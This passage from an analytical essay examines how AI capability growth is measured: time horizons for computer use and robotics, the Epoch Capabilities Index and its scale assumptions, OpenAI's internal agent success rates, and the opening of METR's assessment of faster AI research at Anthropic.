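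But Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. Using only the 31 single-token tests gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the interval. The researchers considered this implausible. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got a horizon of 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the benchmarks Astra had saturated, they got nine minutes.

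The assumed failures are the weak point of these estimates, because Astra might well solve some two-hour problems of a suitable kind without writing anything down, which would make its horizon longer. No single length describes its horizon well. On the individual benchmarks that gave a usable result, it ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for judging whether an AI agent's actions were suspicious. Still, all the combined estimates for this one new model are above seven minutes, which shows that the forecast for 2028 was too cautious.

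### Computer use

Most office work happens on a computer, so AI's level at computer use matters more for the 2030 claim than its level at cybersecurity. The tasks in OSWorld, a test in which agents use ordinary desktop programs, take people a median of about 112 seconds. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that people complete about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. A model that can complete programming tasks that take a person an hour could thus still fail at a desktop task that takes a person two minutes.

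Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a revised version of the test, and a test with much longer tasks has replaced it. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the right amount among messy receipts and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. Opus 4.8 again did best but completed only 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. The completion rate fell towards zero on the longest tasks.

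The agents lost track of instructions, missed new information, guessed when they could have asked the simulated user, and didn't check their work. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often did much of a task but failed to finish it correctly.

*OSWORLD 2.0* gives no time horizon, but the two scores for Opus 4.8 allow a crude estimate. If we assume that all tasks in each test have that test's median length, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes. METR's horizon for the older Opus 4.6 on software tasks was about 40 times as long. Some of this gap exists because the new test deliberately concentrates on situations that are difficult for agents.

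METR's comparison put the time horizon for computer use at about one minute in mid-2025. Growth from one minute to 17 in a year would be about four doublings, or one every three months. This rate is too rough to rely on because it compares results from different tests, but it does not suggest that computer use is improving slowly. There is much better evidence that the current level is low, since an agent that completes a fifth of its 1.6-hour tasks cannot take over most office jobs.

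### Robotics

No comparable series exists for robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated 14 physical tasks by how close robots were to doing them in ordinary use. Only two, picking items in a warehouse and navigating underwater, were in full commercial deployment. Seven, including cooking a simple meal, assembling furniture and taking out the trash, were in the two lowest categories. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people.

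The time a task takes a person would be a poor measure of its difficulty for a robot. Turning a key in a lock takes a person seconds, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of only about 52% on a set of tasks that included it. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate. Under METR's rules, this would count as one very short task done more than 850 times, because people could easily divide the work.

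Predictable surroundings and the robot's ability to handle unfamiliar objects matter more. Warehouses can be arranged to suit a robot, but every kitchen is different. Rivière and Denain consider the difficulty of transferring skills to new settings and objects the main obstacle. They rank it ahead of speed because a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

Their ratings describe only February 2026, so researchers cannot calculate a doubling time from them. To do that, they would have to test robots on the same tasks year after year. Slow progress in robotics would contradict the popular claim that AI capabilities in general double every few months, but it would not refute a forecast about intellectual work.

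| Field | Period | Doubling time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks (METR) | up to mid-2025 | median about 4 months, range 2.5 to 17 | about a hundredfold gap between computer use and software |
| Cybersecurity, 80% success (AISI) | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months; 8 months in the earlier estimate | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5; later models too strong for the suite |
| Cybersecurity, 50% success (Lyptus Research) | since 2019; since 2024 | 9.8 months; 5.7 months | about 3 hours |
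| Machine learning problems (*WeirdML time horizons*) | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months; 5.7 with lower human times | 38 hours; 5 to 13 with lower human times |
| Answers without written reasoning (Think Fast) | forecast for 2028 to 2030 | about 11 months, implied | 3 minutes for GPT-5.5; probably 15 to 40 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Computer use | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | not measured; about 3 months on a crude calculation | about 17 minutes on the same calculation |
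| Robotics (Rivière and Denain) | February 2026 | not measured | 2 of 14 tasks in full commercial deployment |

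## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Doubling times differ between kinds of task, and most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. Epoch AI tries to get round both problems by combining dozens of benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the work, and the index ranks its models against competitors'. The dataset had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

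### How the index combines benchmarks

Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α (alpha). The logistic function σ, which METR also uses for its success curves, links them to the expected score:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark's steepness determines how quickly scores rise around that point as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on the index for WeirdML, but only about 13 for the steeper ARC-AGI.

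In a made-up example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, and a hard one has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2.

| | Ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 150 | 88% | 50% |

Model B's capability is ten points higher, so it scores 15 percentage points higher on the easy benchmark and 38 points higher on the hard one.

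The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. Suppose A has taken only the easy test and B only the hard one. The natural logarithm of A's odds of success (73 to 27) is about 1. Dividing that by the steepness of 0.1 puts A ten points above the easy test's difficulty of 130, at 140. B's score of 50% puts it at the hard test's difficulty, 150. The two models can be compared on the same scale even though they have no test in common.

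This only works if the difficulty and steepness of both tests are known, and these have to be estimated from other models that took both. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, choosing the values that best match the observed scores. It does not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not force scores to rise over time. Ability is hard to estimate from scores near 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

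### Why the index has no doubling time

The scale's zero and unit are a matter of choice. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every steepness by ten. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the original units equals about 24 points.

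On the old scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 66% higher. On the new scale, GPT-5's score is only 19% higher than GPT-4's. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the old scale. At that pace, GPT-5's score would double in just under five years on the old scale and in more than eleven on the new one, although the models and the test results are the same.

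The index can therefore show growth in points per year and whether that growth is speeding up, but not a doubling time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

### The break in 2024

The table shows most of the record scores from GPT-4 onwards in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
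|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
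| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested whether the pace of progress changed in an earlier version of this series. That version covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

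The size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the later pace is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the 90% interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI compared the two lines with a single line on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Across 2,000 random resamples of the records, two lines scored better than one about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other.

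Ho and colleagues had used a similar method, which also put the break in April 2024 and gave a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of two. When they ran the method on simulated data with no speed-up, it still detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, in combination with other evidence.

A gradual acceleration could also look like a sudden break if the break is tested only against a single straight line. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models and compared how well they predicted later ones. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the three measures on which progress had sped up, including the index, but several gradually accelerating curves also did well. The evidence that progress became faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change began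 on any particular date.

Progress in 2026 has stayed close to the faster pace. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 15 points a year, almost exactly the average over the preceding 15 months. No model had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, when the record was about 2.5 points, or two months of progress, below Epoch AI's trend line. o1's record had lasted longer, so the pause was not unusual. In early September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a new record would have needed about 165 points to be on the trend line, and any score from 162 to 171 would have been within the prediction interval.

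### Reasoning models or different benchmarks

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. They could still be the cause, because the method may have dated the break too early. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The two lines used to estimate the break have to meet, so they cannot show a sudden jump and have to bend before it. The newer lines, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, so an estimated break in April is compatible with a jump in September.

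But progress among non-reasoning models also sped up. The top score among them rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, then by ten points in the next 11 months, with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, which makes the period after it look slow, and the early scores are imprecise. Even so, reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration.

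The benchmarks changed at about the same time. Gregory Lewis, who wrote about measuring AI capability in August 2026 as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, points out that many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. Adding such tests shifts the index's measure of general ability towards these models' strengths, so their scores may rise faster than they would on a constant mix of tests. Lewis found that the newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those from before 2024, which fits this explanation but, as he says, is far from conclusive.

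The mix of benchmarks affects individual models' scores. Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. An index with more coding tests would therefore rank them higher.

WeirdML gives Lewis some support. It uses the same kind of machine learning problems throughout, and it was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that showed no acceleration. Epoch AI offers another explanation. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. A fixed set of tests covering the whole period would help distinguish the two explanations, but most tests are either too hard for the models of 2023 or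 too easy for those of 2026.

### Converting points into task length

According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, a gain of about five points goes with one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months.

| Rise in the index | Doublings in a year | Doubling time |
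|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 1.2 | 10 months |
| 8.3 points a year (before the break) | 1.7 | 7.2 months |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models) | 2.8 | 4.3 months |
| 15.5 points a year (after the break) | 3.1 | 3.9 months |

The results are close to METR's doubling times of seven and four months, but they do not independently confirm them, because the five-point rule comes from METR's time horizons. The index does add a separate estimate of when the pace changed, based on many tests that METR did not use.

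Ho and colleagues published the conversion as a formula, in their original units and with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Doubling the horizon takes a gain of ln(2)/3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 points on today's scale. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

The rule is much less accurate for individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 154.6, 155.0 and 156.5 on the index, so their horizons should differ by no more than 30%. But METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about twice as long as the other two models', and GPT-5.4, which scored highest, had the shortest horizon at both success rates.

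People use the conversion mainly for models that METR has not measured or cannot measure precisely. Using it this way assumes that the relationship holds beyond the data, which stop at an 80% horizon of about three hours. The estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours for the newest models, which is 33 times the length of the tasks they completed with the same reliability in OpenAI's own research. Benjamin Todd's estimate from Anthropic's internal index depends on the same assumption.

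Small errors in the rule produce large errors in a forecast several years ahead. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by 49 points between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The time horizon would then grow about 1,900-fold if a doubling takes 4.5 points, about 890-fold if it takes five, and about 290-fold if it takes six.

### Lewis's argument about units

Progress since late 2024 looks linear on the index but explosive when measured in METR's hours. Lewis argues that the two charts show nearly the same thing on different vertical axes and that neither axis measures AI capability in equal units. If so, the data can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, and whether progress is "exponential" or "accelerating" may depend on the choice of scale.

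The logistic function determines the spacing between models on the index. Under this function, an increase from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as one from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues chose it because it was simple and benchmark scores generally follow an S-shaped curve. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

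Lewis thinks that using the same alternative curve for every benchmark would make little difference to the overall picture. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

Task length may not avoid the problem either. Hours are equal units of human time and have a true zero, but they need not be equal units of AI ability. Suppose that tasks come in levels of difficulty and each level takes people twice as long as the one below. An AI system that masters one more level every four months improves by equal steps, yet its time horizon doubles every four months. The exponential growth then comes from how human working time increases with difficulty. Lewis considers this likely, because studies of people doing tests and other tasks find that differences in ability and difficulty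 tend to multiply completion times.

The 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a gain of about seven hours in less than three months. He also points out that if hours were equal units of capability, this would be a larger advance than everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5. Most people would reject that conclusion, and so would have to reject hours as a direct measure of capability.

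The 2024 speed-up in METR's data could be another effect of the scale. METR's suite combines very short questions with longer tasks, and Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, steady improvement would appear to speed up as models moved from the short questions to the longer tasks. METR's chart and the index could then share the same distortion, and their agreement would be weak evidence of a real speed-up. The mix of tasks cannot easily explain the later acceleration, because GPT-4's horizon was already 3.5 minutes, well beyond the longest of the short questions. The horizon doubled every 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.2 months from there to Opus 4.6.

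### What survives a change of scale

The best reply to Lewis is that many forecasts do not need a unit of capability. We can test whether an agent completes a month-long software task half the time, and changing the scale would not change the date on which it first does so. A scale is useful for predicting that date if trends on it continue in a simple way, even if its units are not equal in any deeper sense. The index has done reasonably well by this standard, since its pace in the first half of 2026 matched that of the previous 15 months.

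Some comparisons are also the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. For example, no non-reasoning model matched o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. The margin of error is wide enough that the true delay could be shorter or longer.

A sudden change of pace is nearly as robust. Suppose that ability C rises at a rate r until a certain day and at 2r afterwards, and that someone replaces C with a new measure f(C), where f is a smooth function. The rates on the new scale are

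just before: f′(C) × r, and just after: f′(C) × 2r

Here f′(C) is the number of new units per old unit at that level of ability. It is the same on both sides of the break, so the second rate is still twice the first. Only a scale whose units change abruptly at exactly that level could create or hide the break, for example where one set of tests replaces another.

Gradual acceleration, by contrast, can become steady progress or even a slowdown under a smooth change of scale. It therefore matters whether the 2024 speed-up was sudden or gradual. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves did not settle this.

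Lewis's objection matters most for forecasts beyond the measured range. A straight line on the index and exponential growth in task length give the same forecast only as long as five index points equal one doubling of task length. If each doubling requires a larger gain in ability than the last, the index could keep rising by 14 points a year while the doubling time lengthens. If very long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones, as Cotra suggested, the doubling time could shrink.

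## Success rates on real research work at OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents finish the work that the companies' own researchers give them. Because these tasks come from real work rather than a test, the figures avoid some of the doubts about METR's suite and the benchmarks in the Epoch index. OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are much lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons. The writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts are badly misleading about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

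### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported the first figures, which cover January to July. They come from sessions in which staff used coding agents for their daily work. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

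Leaving out the uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier counts 30 successes, 35 failures and 35 unclear outcomes. The published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%. The true rate would be 30% if every unclear case was a failure and 65% if every one was a success. Small samples also add noise. A rate of 46% from only 50 sessions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

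OpenAI estimated how long its tasks take people rather than timing anyone. Language models' estimates of human times for WeirdML were roughly three to eight times as long as the benchmark creator's own guesses. If OpenAI's estimates were too long by the same factor, its tasks of "two to four hours" would take people between 15 and 80 minutes.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeed at 40% of such tasks and need help with half of those, they complete only 20% alone. METR's agents get no help, so their success rate is most comparable to the rate at which OpenAI's agents finish tasks alone.

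### The rise from March to October

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam notes that OpenAI had changed its method since September, so the two reports' figures do not form a single series.

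The rates differ widely between kinds of work. The second and fourth rows of the table come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others from OpenAI's summary.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
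| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

An agent succeeds nearly 80% of the time when it monitors a training run, but only 25% of the time when it writes serving code. On October's success curve, worked out below, making a task 39 times as long would cause the same drop. Task length may explain some of the gap, because these rates combine short and long tasks. But if most of it comes from the kind of work, an agent's time horizon is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular job.

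### Where success crosses 50%

OpenAI's two bands of task length are enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon. The estimate assumes that every task is as long as the geometric midpoint of its band, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one, and fits METR's success curve to those two points. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 at 2.8 hours and 0.15 at 5.7 hours. The odds halve when the length doubles, so the curve's steepness β is 1, and the odds reach one, or a 50% success rate, at 51 minutes. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a flatter curve with a β of 0.66 and a 50% success rate at 2.2 hours.

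| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon on real research work had a doubling time between METR's old figure of seven months and its newer one of about four. If the difference in the curve's steepness (β) between the two months is only noise, the doubling time is between about three and five months.

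The 80% horizon is far less certain because it is only about a tenth as long as the tasks in the shorter band. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same quirk, in which a worse result on long tasks raises the 80% horizon.

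In September, OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the October curve, an agent has about a one in six chance of finishing a task of three working days without help. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate, so the announcement does not imply that agents can reliably complete multi-day tasks on their own.

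### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's researchers and nine minutes for Google's. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it cannot show growth. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools.

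He then compares these lengths with those implied by the Epoch index, using his rule of five points per doubling. The index implies horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. By his estimate, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

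The longest 80% horizon METR measured in the same data was between three and four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the nine-hour and six-hour figures are estimates. The measured horizon is 12 to 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the 33-fold gap depends on extending the five-point rule beyond METR's data, though the true gap may well be larger than 15-fold because the newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview.

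Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing, matters more for forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The estimate from the two bands supports this, suggesting that the horizon grew 1.3-fold between March and October. OpenAI's own version of the capability index implies 3.8-fold growth over the same months, because it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar, and five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon.

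The result is different at a 50% success rate, and it depends on which model is used for March. In October, benchmark tasks were 18 times as long as OpenAI's real ones, if METR's "working week" for GPT-6 Astra means a horizon of 40 hours. In March the ratio was 14 if Claude Opus 4.6 is taken as the benchmark leader, which would mean that the gap hardly grew. If OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 is used instead, which had a surprisingly short horizon for its time, the ratio was seven, and the gap more than doubled.

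Naam concedes that exponential growth closes a gap in level. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work at OpenAI doubles every five months, it would reach today's benchmark figure in about two years. If it doubles every 19 months, that would take about eight years. So the 33-fold gap alone only slightly weakens a forecast for 2030, but slow growth in the horizon at 80% success would invalidate any forecast that requires reliable agents. The current evidence for slow growth is a few months of data from one company, at a success rate where small changes in the data have large effects.

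### Explanations for the gap

Part of the gap in level probably arises because the two scales are based on different people's times. METR's human times are for people who know the field but have no context for the particular task, according to the later version of its study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI's time estimate for the same task would be much shorter than METR's.

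On METR's own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. At those ratios, 16 minutes of a maintainer's time would equal between 80 minutes and nearly five hours of a contractor's. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold, and his 41-fold gap at Google to between 2.3-fold and 8.2-fold. Naam knows of the effect and puts it at up to tenfold, but replies that his gaps are bigger than that.

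He is right that a factor of ten leaves something unexplained, but the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, not 33 or 41. METR's comparison also covers only four tasks, too few to choose confidently between 5 and 18. But a fixed conversion between the two kinds of time would affect every month equally, so it cannot explain why the horizon on real work grows more slowly.

Unclear requests affect both the measured success rate and its growth. A researcher may ask for something impossible, forget to mention a constraint, or change their mind halfway through, and the classifier may count the result as the agent's failure.

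If a tenth of requests were impossible in both months, success rates on the possible tasks would have been 51% and 39% in October. The estimated 50% horizon for that month would rise from 2.2 to 3 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. The 80% horizon would then have grown 1.7-fold since March instead of 1.3-fold, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to nine. Naam says that such adjustments leave his overall conclusions intact. That is fair for the size of the gap, which no plausible share of impossible requests would close, but less convincing for the doubling time, which this assumption roughly halves.

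A change in the tasks themselves is harder to correct for. People tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, so tasks in the two-to-four-hour band can be harder in October than they were in March. Measured success would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year, which supports this reply to Naam.

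However, the same change can inflate the trend, because researchers also learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those. If a team splits its requests evenly between monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time, the average success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to four fifths of the requests, the average rises to 68% with the same agents. This may have happened at OpenAI, because technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew notably between January and August, and both now have high success rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

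Researchers could separate the two effects by calculating the success rate for each kind and length of work in both months, then weighting October's rates by March's mix. It would be better to give October's agents the requests from March. Until one of these is done, the doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's staff, but weaker evidence of how fast the agents' ability grew.

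The organisations Naam criticises had acknowledged some of this before he wrote. He grants that the *AI 2027* forecasters, who used METR's task lengths, warned that lengths in real work could differ a great deal. Kinniment and colleagues at METR stated in the title of their November update that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". But the AI Futures Project was then moving its forecasts to earlier dates, which thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, attributes to METR's report on progress at Anthropic. The forecast update came out before Naam's essay, so it does not answer his argument about OpenAI's and Google's data.

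### Passing tests and being usable

Both sides can cite more controlled evidence, most of it from METR. In 2025, METR compared automatic scoring of agents' work with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. Agents did worse under holistic scoring. Automatic tests check that code behaves as specified in certain cases. A reviewer also considers whether the code is readable, maintainable, documented, and consistent with the rest of the project.

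METR returned to the question in a March 2026 note on SWE-bench. It found that many patches that pass the benchmark's tests "would not be merged into main", meaning that the project's maintainers would not accept them into the shared version of the code.

The effect on a time horizon depends on how many passing solutions reviewers accept. If they accept three quarters at every task length, an agent has to pass the tests 67% of the time to produce acceptable work half the time. With a β of 1, this halves its 50% horizon and delays each date on the trend by one doubling time. If reviewers accept only half, the agent has to pass the tests every time to reach 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. In the first case, the doubling time doesn't change as long as the accepted share stays the same. It would get shorter if reviewers accepted a larger share of newer models' passing solutions, and longer if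 they accepted a smaller share on longer tasks.

Maintainers can also dislike work by people who lack context, as they did with one contractor's solution in METR's own repository. A high rejection rate for agents' patches therefore doesn't prove that people given the same instructions would do better.

Lee adds that colleagues in real workplaces may disagree about whether someone did a job well. OpenAI's data include such work only where the outcome was clear enough to classify.

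### The developer trial and its follow-up

METR's 2025 randomised trial measured how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI, which is closer to measuring economic value. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks.

A simple calculation shows how a capable agent can slow people down. Let t be the time someone needs to do a task alone, p the agent's success rate, and c the time it takes to write the request and check the result. If the person has to do the whole task after each failure, the expected time with the agent is

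c + (1 − p) × t

The agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need for the task. For a three-hour task, that limit is 41 minutes at a 23% success rate and 83 minutes at 46%. For a ten-minute task at 79%, it is about eight minutes. The calculation assumes that checking catches every failure. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, and the added time can eliminate the saving.

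METR's 2026 follow-up suggests that AI no longer slows developers down and that more recent models speed them up materially, but METR no longer considers this type of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 50% of the time on half of them and 10% on the rest. The true saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds the tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is only 10%.

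Working with several agents at once also distorts the measurement. If a developer would need an hour for each of three tasks, running three agents in parallel might mean that each task takes 90 minutes from start to finish. The time per task rises by half, even though the developer finishes three hours of work in 90 minutes. METR therefore expects the true speed-up was larger than the raw data suggest, and it has begun to look at alternatives such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

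More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time by mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The median researcher's use that month would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. In one internal survey, the median respondent would rather have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months than lose frontier coding agents. In another, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

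These answers come from researchers who work for a company that sells the product and who don't pay the list price themselves. Still, their heavy use suggests that agents are useful for tasks longer than 16 minutes. An agent that fails half the time can be worth having if requests are cheap and failures are easy to spot. A short 80% horizon mainly limits which tasks people can hand over without checking the results.

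OpenAI's rates also cover only the work that its researchers chose to delegate. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training stages and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. The researchers thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas are worth testing, though one had "no confidence" that this would last.

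## METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures measure how often agents finish researchers' requests, but not whether the company's models improve faster as a result. METR investigated that question at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from using AI in its own research.

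### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

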